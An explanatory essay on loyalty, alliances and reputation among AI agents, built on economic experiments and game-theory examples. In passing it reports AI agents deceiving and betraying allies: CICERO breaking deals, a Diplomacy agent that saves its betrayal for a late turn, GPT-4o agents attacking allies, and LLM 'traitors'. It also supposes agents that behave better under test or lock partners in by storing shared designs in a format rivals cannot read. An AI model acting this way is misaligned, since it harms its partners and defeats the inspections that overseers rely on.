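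The possibility of leaving may also change how people behave while they stay. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022), in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, studied this with 1,039 people in the United States and Japan, who played a trust game online. One player, the truster, had 100 points and could send any number of them to the other, the responder. The points sent tripled, and the responder decided what share to return. The truster could then punish the responder up to five times, each time giving up 10 points to take away 30.

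Participants played once in each role. They believed their partner was a person, but it was a program. The researchers told half of the participants beforehand that they could switch partners after the two games and that their partner could leave too, and the other half that they would keep the same partner.

Overall, this information did not change how much people returned or punished. Their beliefs about everyday life were better predictors. In their first game, people who thought those around them could easily find new relationships returned more points and paid less to punish. Among Americans, the link between this belief and returning more points appeared only in the half who could switch. But these are correlations, and the points were worth no real money, so the study does not show that easier switching makes people more generous.

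The experiment is more informative about why people leave. Of the 505 participants who could switch, 37.8% chose to. The odds of leaving were more than four times as high if the responder had returned 20% of the points instead of 50%, and about three times as high if the truster had punished the participant.

Punishment drove away people who had behaved reasonably. When a responder returned 40%, both players were better off and ended with nearly equal totals. The program still punished about half of the responders who did this. Of the 37 it punished, 27 wanted a new partner, compared with 12 of the 42 it left alone. Participants who paid more to punish were also slightly more likely to leave afterwards, so they were probably not trying to reform a partner they meant to keep.

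Correcting a partner is risky when the partner can easily leave. A loyal partner is useful partly because one can complain to it without losing it, which is close to Hirschman's argument for loyalty. AI agents may need less loyalty for this purpose, because a developer can design a supplier's agent to treat a complaint about, for example, 200 missing jars as information about its stock rather than as a reason to leave.

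### A substitute for enforcement

Where no one can enforce a contract, people may rely on partners they know. *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) compared laboratory markets with and without contract enforcement. With enforcement, most trades were one-off deals and long relationships were essentially absent. The vast majority of trades began with an offer open to everyone, and traders did not care whom they dealt with. Without enforcement, the market broke up into "bilateral trading islands", pairs that traded with each other repeatedly. Successful pairs shared the gains generously and delivered high quality from the start.

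The shortage of jobs in this market may explain the early generosity. There were more workers than jobs, so a worker who shirked and lost a job might not find another. When agents can switch freely, they cannot all cooperate with every stranger from the start.

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2008), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, removed that threat. In each session, ten firms competed for seven workers over 15 periods. Each firm could hire only one worker at a time, so a worker could always find another job. Firms made offers either publicly or to one particular worker, and each offer included a wage and a requested effort level from 1 to 10. A worker who accepted could then choose any effort level, whatever the firm had requested. The firm earned ten times the worker's effort level, minus the wage, and higher effort cost the worker more.

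Everyone knew that the market would close after period 15. If all the participants had cared only about money, and had known this about one another, no worker would have made more than the minimum effort. A worker loses nothing by shirking in the last period. Since everyone can foresee this, good work in period 14 earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

The researchers compared three versions of the market, using 255 students in all:

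| Version | Could a third party enforce effort? | Could traders recognise earlier partners? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | No | Yes | Many long relationships, and high effort that fell sharply near the end |
| Enforced contracts | Yes | Yes | Far fewer long relationships |
| New identities every period | No | No | No way to maintain relationships, and much lower effort |

In the main version, firms gave their current workers a reason to stay honest by paying them more than other firms offered. This higher wage depended on good work in the previous period, and a worker who supplied the maximum effort was almost certain to get it again. Other firms offered less, possibly because they expected less effort from workers who had switched. A worker who shirked could find a new job immediately, but at a lower starting wage, which served the same purpose as a trust-building phase.

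Long relationships were less common than in the earlier market, where workers had feared unemployment. The market as a whole performed no worse, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that firms paid higher wages when workers were scarce and that workers put in more effort in return. Cooperation in these markets therefore did not depend on how common long relationships were.

Much of the good behaviour was probably calculated. In the main version, workers' effort fell sharply as the last period approached and they had less future income to protect, whereas a firmly loyal worker would have kept it up. People also formed far fewer lasting ties when a third party enforced the contracts, although they were still free to form them. This kind of loyalty substitutes for enforcement, so AI agents would need it less wherever they could make binding agreements.

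Loyal relationships between AI agents would require the agents to keep recognisable identities. If an agent returned under a new name every week, its partners could not recognise it, just as students in an experiment could not recognise one another when they got new identities every period. A firm can offer its current worker better terms because it has evidence of how that worker behaves. After an AI agent was retrained, that kind of evidence might no longer apply, so a careful partner would have to go back to the terms it offers strangers.

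### Forgiving a slip

Leaving a partner that defects protects cooperation, but less well when agents make mistakes. Suppose *b* = 3, δ = 0.8, there is one trial round, and in every later round each agent has a 5% chance of a *slip*, in which it tries to cooperate but fails. Its partner cannot tell a slip from deliberate cheating.

Without slips, agents spend four rounds in five, or 80% of their time, past the trial. If agents leave at every slip, a partnership that has passed the trial continues only if chance spares it and neither agent slips:

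0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.722

The average number of rounds after the trial is then 0.8/(1 − 0.722), or about 2.88. Adding the trial round gives 3.88 rounds in all, and 2.88/3.88 is about 74%.

The agents' earnings fall too. Without slips, they average 1.60 a round. When slips occur but everyone overlooks them, they average 1.52, because some help fails to arrive. If agents leave at every slip, the average drops to 1.41. The agent that leaves shares in this loss because it has to go through another trial.

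Tolerance would recover some of the loss, but it weakens deterrence. If agents overlook every defection, a cheat can exploit the same partner for as long as the partnership lasts. If they overlook only the first, a cheat can defect twice against each partner before moving on. Allowing for the partner's slips, each defection earns the cheat 3 × 0.95 = 2.85. The cheat gets this with probability 0.8 in the second round and 0.64 in the third, and its partnerships last 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 rounds on average. It therefore earns 1.68 a round, while honest agents can earn at most 1.52.

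Agents do better if they forgive at random. Suppose an agent stays after a defection with a probability of one in four. An honest agent then averages 1.44 a round, and one that cheats in every round after the trial averages 1.43, so agents could hardly be more tolerant without making cheating worthwhile. The share of time agents spend past the trial rises only from 74% to about 76%. At these values, tolerance can recover about a quarter of what agents lose to slips before cheating becomes the better strategy.

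Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara have studied a different kind of tolerance, towards partners who defect early on. They prove in a 2021 working paper that partner-switching games have infinitely many *tolerant equilibria*, according to *Theory and Experiment of Social Games*, a project summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research. In these equilibria, some agents put up with a few betrayals in the hope of establishing cooperation, while others may always defect and leave. The tolerant agents do no worse than the others, because they benefit from long partnerships when they meet each other.

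The project also ran an experiment with people in Japan. Participants used all the strategies in the simplest of these equilibria, in which tolerance lasts one period, but not in the proportions the theory predicts. A preliminary analysis of the same experiment in Pakistan and Thailand found similar trends in cooperation within partnerships, with slightly different levels of tolerance. So people who are free to leave do give some partners a second chance to begin cooperating, but this result does not settle how to treat an established partner that has a lapse in cooperation.

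AI agents might avoid the trade-off by reducing the uncertainty that causes it. A supplier's agent could show its partner a log of the network fault that delayed an order. If the partner had good reason to believe the log, it could forgive accidents and still stop dealing with suppliers that cheat. Cheating suppliers would have a reason to forge such logs, so the advantage depends on records that neither side can alter alone.

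### Help that cannot soon be repaid

Sometimes a partner fails because it is in trouble and needs more help than it can return. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called this problem the *banker's paradox* in a 1996 paper on the evolution of friendship. A bank with limited money prefers to lend to people who are likely to repay, but those who need a loan most are often the worst risks, so they are the least likely to get one. Tooby and Cosmides argued that our ancestors faced the same difficulty when they were ill or injured. Anyone who helped only in return for later favours would have done better to help somebody healthier.

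Their answer was that people benefit from being irreplaceable. If a woman is the only one in her band who can treat snakebites, the others have a stake in her survival, so it makes sense for them to feed her through a long illness even if she never repays the food. Friends who value someone for qualities they cannot find elsewhere have a similar reason to help in hard times, when friends who were there only to exchange favours tend to disappear.

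We can quantify this with the jar example. Suppose the supplier's furnace breaks down, and the supplier will go out of business unless the purchasing agent gives it money it can never repay. With the money, it will be back next week. Suppose also that there are no slips, *b* is still 3, δ is still 0.8 and the trial still lasts one round.

If the supplier fails, the purchasing agent goes through a trial round with another one. It misses one round of cooperation worth 2, which it would have had with probability 0.8. A self-interested agent would therefore pay up to 1.6 to save the supplier. It would pay nothing if new suppliers needed no trial. But if nobody else could make the jar, it would lose 2 in every round that the partnership would have survived:

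2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 8

The purchasing agent would now pay up to 8 for the same rescue. A supplier that needs 5 survives only if it is irreplaceable or the agent is loyal enough to pay more than the partnership is worth to the agent.

Two firms might both want such loyalty before they knew which of them would need help, much as people buy insurance before a fire. The arrangement would have to bind both firms, because otherwise a supplier could accept the rescue and then leave for a richer customer.

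There are more cautious ways to give help. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015), a review of research on kindness to strangers, points out that people can often split a large favour into small ones and make each instalment depend on how the other person responded to the last. This turns a single decision into a repeated game. The review also suggests that helping strangers may be a way to find cooperative people and form relationships with them. Neither idea is much use to the supplier with the broken furnace, because it has nothing to give back between instalments and needs to have a partner already.

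The banker's paradox applies more naturally to the firms behind AI agents than to the agents themselves. An owner can restart a crashed agent from a saved copy, so the agent rarely needs a friend's help to recover. Because it is easy to copy, it is also easy to replace, so its partners have little reason to rescue it. The supplier behind the agent may still need rescuing, and it may be hard to replace because of its furnace or a month of shared design work.

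If agents keep only the partners they cannot replace, an agent also has an incentive to make itself hard to replace. For example, it could store the shared designs in a format that no rival can read. The jam maker would then stay because leaving had become difficult, and it would be worse off than if it had been free to go.

### A disposition that others can detect

In most of these cases, an agent that only calculated its own interest would behave loyally only some of the time. The economist Robert Frank argued that being the kind of person who does not calculate can be an advantage. In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, he considered ventures in which a partner could cheat undetected. Someone who would feel too guilty to cheat is a better partner in such a venture than someone who is merely prudent, so others will seek that person out. *It pays to be nice* (Serdarevic, Strømland and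 Tjøtta, 2021) summarises the theory as saying that moral feelings act as a form of self-control against the temptation of short-term gain.

This benefit arises only if other people can recognise the disposition. If they cannot, the honest person gives up the gains from cheating and gets no better partners in return. The signs of honesty must also be hard to fake, or cheats will display them too. Frank thought that outward signs of emotion, such as blushing, are often hard to fake because people have limited control over them.

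A one-off deal shows how accurate the signs of loyalty have to be. A supplier first delivers jars that cost it 1 and are worth 3 to the buyer. The buyer can then return a favor with the same cost and value, or disappear. A loyal buyer ends up with 2 and a disloyal one with 3. The supplier gains 2 from a loyal buyer and loses 1 to a disloyal one, so it will deliver only if at least a third of the buyers it trusts are loyal.

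Suppose that only one buyer in five is loyal. If the supplier cannot tell loyal buyers from disloyal ones, it delivers to nobody. Suppose next that 80% of loyal buyers show a sign of loyalty, and only 20% of disloyal buyers do. Half of the buyers who show the sign are then loyal, and the supplier delivers to everyone who shows it. Loyal buyers earn 1.6 on average, and disloyal buyers earn 0.6. But if disloyal buyers learn to fake the sign 60% of the time, only a quarter of the buyers who show it are loyal. The supplier then stops delivering, and loyal buyers earn nothing.

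As long as the supplier delivers, loyal buyers earn more than disloyal ones only if they show the sign more than *b*/(*b* − 1) times as often, or 1.5 times when *b* is 3. Frank expected cheats to persist even where the signs were good, because checking people takes effort and few bother when nearly everyone is honest.

Serdarevic and colleagues tested whether cooperative people do better when partners can choose each other. They first asked participants how much they would contribute in a single game for each amount an anonymous partner might contribute, and used the answers to identify cooperators and free riders. The participants then played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of five or nine. Each unit a player contributed reduced that player's earnings by 0.3 and raised the partner's by 0.7, which corresponds to a *b* of about 2.3. Pairs formed by mutual consent in some groups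 and at random in others. Because groups had an odd number of members, one person in each group had no partner each round and earned nothing.

When people could choose partners, cooperators earned more than free riders and were less likely to end up alone. Having this choice raised cooperators' earnings and lowered those of free riders. The researchers measured people's inclinations before the repeated game began, so these results are better evidence about disposition than a simple comparison of helpful and unhelpful players would be. However, being left out was costly, so this was not a market with costless switching. Participants also judged one another by their past dealings, so the experiment did not test Frank's claim that people can recognise honesty in advance.

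The free riders could have copied the cooperators for most of the 20 rounds, but on average they did not do it well enough to earn as much as the cooperators did. Serdarevic and colleagues suggest that this is psychologically difficult because a free rider is tempted to take the money in every round. An AI agent may not have this difficulty. If it could calculate that honesty would earn it more until round 19, it could be honest until then, and its partners would learn little about its disposition from its record.

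A cooperative disposition can also arise without anybody detecting it. In simulations by Delton and co-authors, discussed by Arai and colleagues, agents evolved to cooperate even when they had good reason to think they would never meet their partner again. This is probably because an agent loses more by mistaking a lasting relationship for a single encounter than by making the opposite mistake. Suppose two agents can deal only with each other, with *b* at 3 and δ at 0.8, and one is unsure whether there will be any further rounds. By cooperating, it gives up 1 now to protect a future worth 8, so it should cooperate if the chance of a lasting relationship is above one in eight. This can look like kindness to a stranger. An AI agent that can move to a new partner without loss has less to protect in any one relationship, and one with reliable information about whether its partner will return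 has less need to guess.

Inspecting an AI agent might reveal its loyalty better than blushing reveals a person's. A purchasing agent's owner could let the supplier read the agent's instructions or test a copy of it with thousands of simulated temptations. The results would apply only to the version the supplier inspected, which the owner could replace the next day. They would also mislead the supplier if the agent could tell a test from a real deal and behaved better in the test.

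Another drawback of accurate inspection is that it shows a partner how much it can take before the agent leaves. A supplier that can read the jam maker's instruction to its agent not to leave for a saving of less than 5% knows that it can charge almost 5% more than its rivals and keep the order. A loyal supplier will not take advantage of this, but with any other supplier, the jam maker would do better to show that its agent is honest and keep the threshold secret.

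## Why do alliances of three or more agents break up?

An agent that leaves its partner for a stranger has to build a new working relationship from the beginning. But when both partners already know a third agent, that agent can make either of them an offer directly. Accepting is not cheating, so a rule against cheats would not stop a partner from leaving. An alliance can therefore break up even when every agent tells the truth and delivers what it promised.

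### Three agents and one rebate

Suppose a glassworks offers three jam makers a rebate worth 1 on a single joint order of jars. The firms' purchasing agents are A, B and C. Any two firms order enough to earn the rebate, and adding the third order earns nothing more. The agents have to agree on how to divide the rebate, and an agent outside the deal gets 0. Game theorists call this the *majority game* because any two of the three agents can decide the outcome.

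Suppose any two of three agents, A, B and C, can form an alliance and split a payoff of 1, leaving the third with nothing. A and B first agree to take 0.5 each. C would get nothing, so it offers B 0.6 to switch sides and keeps 0.4. That leaves A with nothing, and A can offer C more than 0.4 to leave B. B then makes A a better offer to win it back.

| Step | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
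| A and B agree | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C bids for B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A bids for C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B bids for A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each bid benefited the agent that made it and the agent that accepted it, but after three bids all the agents were back where they started.

A cleverer division would not help. Call the three shares *a*, *b* and *c*. Any two agents can get 1 by themselves, so a division is safe from a better offer only if every pair already receives at least 1:

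*a* + *b* ≥ 1, *b* + *c* ≥ 1, *a* + *c* ≥ 1

Adding these conditions gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 3, because each share appears in two of them. The shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide. Even an equal split fails, because any two agents together receive 2/3 and could get 1 by forming a pair.

The *core* of a game is the set of divisions for which no group of agents could make all its members better off by acting on its own. In the majority game the core is empty. The bidding would still stop eventually, perhaps because the order is due on Monday, but the winners would be whichever two agents made the last deal. Software that exchanges offers in milliseconds could change allies many times before then.

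The core is empty because any two agents can earn the rebate without the third. If the rebate required all three orders, no pair could earn anything alone, and every division that gave nobody a negative share would be in the core. Two orders could also earn a smaller rebate than three. If three orders earn 1, no pair gains by leaving an equal split as long as two orders earn no more than 2/3.

### The price of holding a pair together

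If B were loyal to A, B would reject C's offer of 0.6 and the bidding would end immediately. A penalty for leaving could have the same effect if someone can collect it.

Suppose A and B split a rebate of 1 equally, and an agent that leaves its ally pays a penalty *p*. C can offer B at most the whole rebate, which would leave B with 1 − *p*. If *p* is at least 0.5, this is no more than B already has, so B has no reason to accept any offer from C. If *p* is smaller, C can make B an offer worth accepting. For example, when *p* is 0.2, C can offer B 0.8 and keep 0.2, and B still has 0.6 after paying the penalty.

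The same threshold applies to loyalty. B must be willing to give up an extra 0.5, as much as it earns from the alliance, to be safe from every offer. An instruction not to leave for a gain of less than 5% would be far too weak. Unequal pairs need even more protection, because C will bid for the member with the smaller share. If A has 0.6 and B has 0.4, B must be willing to give up at least 0.6.

Once the penalty protects the alliance between A and B, that alliance is perfectly stable and C gets nothing, whatever it offers. Loyalty between A and B would also make their alliance stable, but it wouldn't ensure a fair division.

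A smaller penalty is enough to protect an equal three-way split. Two agents that wanted to drop the third would both have to break the agreement, and each would incur the penalty *p*. They would have 1 − 2*p* between them instead of 2/3, so a penalty of 1/6 is enough to stop them. A marketplace that set exit penalties at 1/4 would therefore protect the equal trio but leave every pair open to a better offer. With penalties above 1/2, an equal pair is safe too, which gives two agents that find each other early an incentive to sign before the third arrives.

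### When an ally has to move first

In the majority game, the only danger is that an ally will leave. In other games with three or more players, an ally may also fail to do what it promised. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied games in which one player's gain is always a loss to the others. They defined an *alliance dilemma* as a social dilemma that arises between two players once the behaviour of the rest is fixed. The two would do better by working together against the others, but each can gain by letting its ally down, or fears that its ally will do so. The researchers generated 1,000 simple, random three-player games and found an alliance dilemma in 54% of them.

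In one example, a game called Matching, three players each choose between two actions. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. If one chooses differently from the other two, that player gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose one player always picks the first action. The other two would do better if both switched to the second, but if only one switched, it would get nothing. Agents that learned by trial and error ended up copying the player that never switched.

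The researchers' longer test was a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player either gives one of these chips to another player or throws it away. When the chips run out, the player that has received the most from others wins a prize of 1, which is shared if players tie. Giving a chip away only helps a rival, so if everyone else throws chips away, a player should do the same. All three then tie at zero chips. Two players who exchanged chips would tie for first place and leave the third with nothing, but either could accept a chip and give none back.

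Three agents that learned independently soon discarded all their chips. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that returned every gift, the agent facing it learned to give. The learning agents could benefit from a partner that already reciprocated, but they did not develop reciprocity on their own.

The researchers then added contracts. On each turn, an agent could propose a partner, an action for that partner and an action for itself. If two agents made the same proposal, the software forced both to carry it out. In another version, agents could break a contract, but an agent that failed to do what it had promised within six turns lost 1, the value of the whole prize.

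| Agents in the Gifting game | Typical payoffs |
|---|---|
| Three independent learners | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Two able to sign binding contracts, one not | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Three able to sign contracts backed by a penalty | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

When all three agents could sign binding contracts, their rewards fluctuated during training as they competed to be in the two-agent alliance. The contracts solved the problem of trust between allies but didn't determine which agents would ally.

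Agents had difficulty learning from the penalty. Early in training, they acted almost at random and so broke the contracts they signed, which taught them not to sign. Hughes and colleagues had to push agents into random contracts often enough for them to learn that they could keep one. Even then, agents gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because some still broke their promises.

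The agents in this experiment were small networks that could not talk, so it is a poor guide to how today's agents would negotiate. Its result about payoffs depends less on the technology, because the prize was always 1 and the two allies gained exactly what the third player lost.

### Promises on a crowded board

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers just before the First World War. A unit often needs support from another player's unit to win a battle, so players need allies. They negotiate before each turn and then move simultaneously, and no rule requires them to keep their promises.

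In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) added two kinds of deals to agents that already played Diplomacy without communicating. In one version, a pair of agents could agree not to attack each other for a turn, and in the other, they could agree on the exact move of every unit they had. When the software enforced these deals, agents that could negotiate won up to 1.56 times as often as those that couldn't with the peace agreements, and up to 2.49 times as often with the detailed plans.

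The researchers then let some agents break their word. A promise-breaker assumed that its partner would honour the deal and chose its own best move on that basis. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their promises.

Some agents responded by ignoring a promise-breaker for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the advantage of breaking promises but did not always remove it. Other agents retaliated, which worked better. They chose moves that raised their own chance of winning and lowered the offender's, giving both aims equal weight. When retaliators outnumbered promise-breakers, the promise-breakers won much less often than the retaliators.

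In *Diplomacy*, leaving the alliance is a poor defence against a cheat, because the cheat is still a neighbour and there are only five other players to ally with. But the cheat can't get away either, so its victims can retaliate.

Kramár and colleagues tuned a promise-breaker to do as well as it could against six retaliators. It kept its word until a turn when breaking it would bring a large gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. With the peace agreements, it honoured 99.8% of its deals. When it broke one, it did so on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53.1% of the games in which it broke a deal, although this must partly reflect the strong position it had waited for. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the retaliators.

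This agent fits the definition of loyalty on nearly every turn, because it passes up small gains from cheating, but it cheats on the turn when its ally has the most to lose. Retaliation keeps it honest almost all the time but gives it no reason to be honest at the end. Workers in the laboratory markets similarly put in less effort as the last period approached.

Retaliation also takes moves that an agent could use to win, so each agent would prefer the others to do it. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of retaliators is only close to an equilibrium, and that learning agents might gradually stop punishing or start breaking promises themselves.

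CICERO, a *Diplomacy* program from Meta that could beat human experts, behaved similarly towards its human opponents. Its developers described it as "largely honest and helpful" and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, disputes this, citing game transcripts in which CICERO broke deals it had made and turned on its allies once the alliances stopped helping it win. *Diplomacy* makes such behaviour likely because a player who wants to win outright must eventually defeat every ally. The three jam makers face a milder version of this conflict because they compete for one rebate. A jam maker and its glass supplier avoid it because each can prosper without ruining the other.

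### Do long alliances make loyal allies?

People who play *Diplomacy* betray old allies less often than new ones. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) analysed 249 online games. It counted a series of supporting moves between two players as a friendship and an attack on a friend as a betrayal. A friendship that had lasted two seasons of the game had a 35% chance of ending, while the chance of betrayal was 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. Friends were about five times as likely to become enemies as enemies were to become friends.

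Allies may become more loyal the longer they stay together. After helping each other for ten seasons, they may have come to trust each other, or may have arranged their armies so that an attack would hurt both. But the same figures could come from selection, if unreliable pairs break up early and reliable ones remain.

A made-up example shows how much selection could lower the rate at which friendships end, even if no pair becomes more loyal. Suppose half of all new friendships have a 50% chance of ending each season and the other half have a 20% chance. In the first season, 35% of friendships end. After five seasons, about 3% of the fragile friendships survive, compared with 33% of the solid ones. Of the friendships that remain, 23% end in the next season, a rate about a third lower than in the first.

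Niculae and colleagues studied the language of betrayal, so they compared each betrayed friendship with a lasting one of similar length from a similar stage of the game. They did not try to separate the two explanations, but the difference matters for anyone designing a market for agents. If time together creates loyalty, rules that keep agents together longer will produce more of it. But if time only reveals which pairs are sound, the same rules will trap agents in bad partnerships, as happened to about a third of the people with fixed partners in the Brussels experiment.

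The messages contained few obvious signs of a coming betrayal. In the seasons before one, the future betrayer expressed more positive feeling than the victim, and the victim talked more about plans for future turns. A computer model could use such imbalances to predict betrayal better than the players had. Friendly words alone did not indicate loyalty, and a language model can produce them easily.

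### Language models as allies

Unlike the agents in the earlier experiments, language models can negotiate in ordinary speech. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that much of the research on these models in negotiation games focuses more on who wins than on what the models say while negotiating. Two other studies examine more closely how these agents treat their allies, although both used models that have since been surpassed.

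In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) had ten copies of one model play a game of hidden roles. Three were traitors, who knew one another and secretly eliminated one of the seven faithful agents each night. By day, all the survivors talked and then voted to eliminate a suspect. Curvo ran ten games with each of three models.

The traitors always voted together. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because they were assigned to the same side and instructed to deceive the rest. A traitor could not change sides, and no faithful agent could make it an offer.

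The results are better evidence of how hard it is for an honest majority to recognise an alliance against it. When every player was OpenAI's GPT-4o, 93% of traitors survived, and only 10% of the votes cast by faithful agents named a traitor. Random voting would have done better, since three of the eight other survivors were traitors at the first vote and a guess would have been right 37.5% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, about 55% of faithful votes were correct and a third of traitors survived. Because every player in a game used the same model, these results cannot show whether GPT-4o is unusually good at lying or unusually easy to fool. The sample was also small, at ten games per model.

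*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents could choose their allies and abandon them. Most runs began with 25 residents, all using GPT-4o, who shared three factories. Each resident started with about eight units of resources, used up about one a day, and was removed if it ran out. Residents could talk, give each other resources, or attack. Attacks were more likely to succeed against poorer residents, and an attacker with two more units than its victim succeeded 88% of the time. A successful attacker eliminated its victim and took everything the victim had, and an attacker that failed lost nothing.

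A calculating agent had little reason to be loyal under these rules, because a dead ally could not retaliate and the survivors remembered only the last three days. Yet when the agents had no instructions about values, roughly nine in ten of the acts that the researchers classed as cooperation or betrayal were cooperation. Something other than the game's penalties must have kept most of them from betraying their allies, and the agents' training is the most likely source.

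In the condition without benevolence, the researchers removed that restraint with a short prompt telling agents to be indifferent to others' needs and focus on their own advantage. GPT-4o's benevolence score on a values questionnaire fell from 5.48 out of 6 to 1.21. When every agent had this prompt, the population quickly collapsed.

In one alliance recorded in the logs, agent 9 sent agent 12 a gift with a message about strengthening their alliance. On day 24, agent 12 was short of resources and listed agent 9 among its key allies. Agent 9 thanked agent 12 for its help and suggested they discuss a merger to secure their future. It then attacked agent 12 with the message "Sorry, it's just business." In its notes that morning, agent 9 had planned to maintain the alliance because it might be useful in future attacks.

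A prompt that told agents to value power produced another kind of opportunism. Agent 15 invited agent 0 to join it in attacking agent 13, then attacked agent 0 instead. Across the runs, emphasis on power correlated with betrayal (0.87) and, less strongly, with cooperation (0.67). Both make sense if an agent needs allies to gain power but can gain more by betraying them.

A community could also become fragile when only some of its members were selfish. When about half the agents were given the selfish prompt, the gap between the community's stable size and the size below which it tended to collapse shrank from 19 residents to about five. The proportion of selfish agents at which the community suddenly did much worse is less certain. Zhang and colleagues put it at around 25% in one part of the paper and around 50% in another, and ran only three simulations at each proportion.

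The study shows that two sentences in a prompt can be enough to make an agent betray its allies, even when the model and the rules stay the same. It doesn't show that ordinary agents start betraying allies on their own, since the prompt strongly encouraged betrayal. The study also describes a harsh world with scarce food and no courts. Another language model counted the betrayals, although the researchers found no errors in a sample of 30 passages they checked by hand.

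## Can a public record take the place of a lasting tie?

An agent that betrays a partner risks more when others hear about it, because it can also lose potential partners it has never met. This risk may allow agents to cooperate without staying together for long. Economists call it *community enforcement* when agents that a cheat never harmed help to punish it. Such enforcement usually relies on *reputation*, which is information about an agent's past conduct that reaches partners who were not there. Some of the earliest theory, however, concerned groups without such information.

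### Defection that spreads

Suppose a market pairs 1,000 agents at random every round. The agents can't recognise one another, and each sees only what its own partners do. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that this rule can deter cheating. A cheat turns its partner into a defector, and the two turn two more agents in the next round. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round, so the cheat soon has hardly anyone left to exploit.

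*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) explains that the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents, so fairly large groups can use the threat. But the threat weakens as the group grows. Suppose the jar payoffs apply, with *b* at 3, and the market has a 90% chance of running for another round. An honest agent then expects to earn 20. In a market of 1,000 agents, defection reaches most of them in about ten rounds, and an agent that starts cheating expects to earn about 19. In a market of a million, defection takes about twenty rounds to reach most agents, and the cheater expects to earn about 26, which is more than it would earn by staying honest.

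An innocent mistake sets off the same collapse. Agents may also be unwilling to pass the punishment on, because a patient agent that has just met a defector might do better to keep cooperating and slow the spread. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) addresses both problems. In one version of its solution, a random signal that everyone can see occasionally restarts cooperation. This makes the punishment mild enough that agents are willing to spread it, and it lets the market recover from rare errors. The errors have to be rare across the whole market, though. If each of 1,000 agents fails once in 1,000 rounds, at least one agent fails in most rounds.

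Agents that always defect do more damage than occasional mistakes. Wolitzky describes a result he proved with Takuo Sugaya. If each agent has even a small, independent chance of being a permanent defector, the average payoff in a large enough anonymous market falls almost to what it would be if everyone defected, however patient the other agents are. When some permanent defectors are already present, one more hardly changes what anybody sees, so an ordinary agent loses almost nothing by behaving like them. A large market of AI agents would probably contain a few permanent defectors, if only because some had been given bad instructions.

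Letting agents recognise each other makes cooperation possible only if the same pairs meet often, so it still depends on lasting ties. Gossip is more promising. It can restore cooperation if partners tell each other what they think of every other agent in the market, because the amount of information they exchange then grows with the market. A public record supplies this kind of information without agents having to talk to each other.

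### What a record has to contain

People treat strangers according to their records. In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) studied an online community whose members do each other services for free. They created new profiles that differed only in their history of serving others, then used them to send requests to members around the world. Members were more likely to help the profiles with a record of serving others.

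The simplest kind of record, a *first-order record*, can mislead because it contains only what an agent itself did. Suppose a supplier has cheated five buyers, and the jam maker's purchasing agent meets that supplier next and sensibly withholds its forecast. The purchasing agent's record now contains a defection, and the next supplier can't tell the agent from a cheat.

*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) shows when first-order records can support cooperation. In its model, an agent's record counts its defections, and errors sometimes add one when it cooperated. An agent is in good standing while its count is below *K*. Two agents cooperate if both are in good standing, and otherwise both defect. *K* has to be high enough to keep errors from putting too many cooperative agents in bad standing. But if it is too high, an agent with a clean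 record can defect freely until its count nears *K*.

Agents will follow this rule only if avoiding a mark is worth more to them than the gain from cheating. Otherwise they would cheat partners in good standing. It must also be worth less than the loss from cooperating with a defector, or they would cooperate with partners in bad standing too. In the jar example, the gain and the loss are both 1, so no value meets both conditions. An agent that cares enough about its record to be honest with good partners will also cooperate with cheats, so cheats go unpunished.

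The full condition is stricter. Let *g* be the extra gain from cheating a cooperator and *l* the loss from cooperating with a defector, each divided by what an agent gains from mutual cooperation. The rule can be an equilibrium in which every agent strictly prefers to follow it only if

*g* < *l*/(1 + *l*)

In the jar example, *g* and *l* are both 1/2 and the right side is 1/3, so the condition fails. It fails for every value of *b*, because *g* and *l* are always equal in this version of the prisoner's dilemma. But if the jars are custom-made and each side's preparations are useless when the other cheats, a cheated agent might lose 5 instead of 1. Then *l* is 2.5, the right side is about 0.71, and the condition holds. If agents stay in the market for a long time and errors are rare, this rule can keep up to 71% of them cooperating.

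Agents in the original jar example could still punish cheats if they were exactly indifferent between punishing and cooperating. A developer could program them to punish in such cases. But the slightest change in payoffs would give some of them a reason to stop punishing.

A sturdier solution is a *higher-order record*, which also contains information about the other side of each deal. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) describe a demanding version in *Stern-Judging*. An agent earns a good reputation by helping agents with good reputations and refusing those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Applying this rule requires knowing the partner's reputation at the time, which depends on the reputations of the partner's own earlier partners, and so on.

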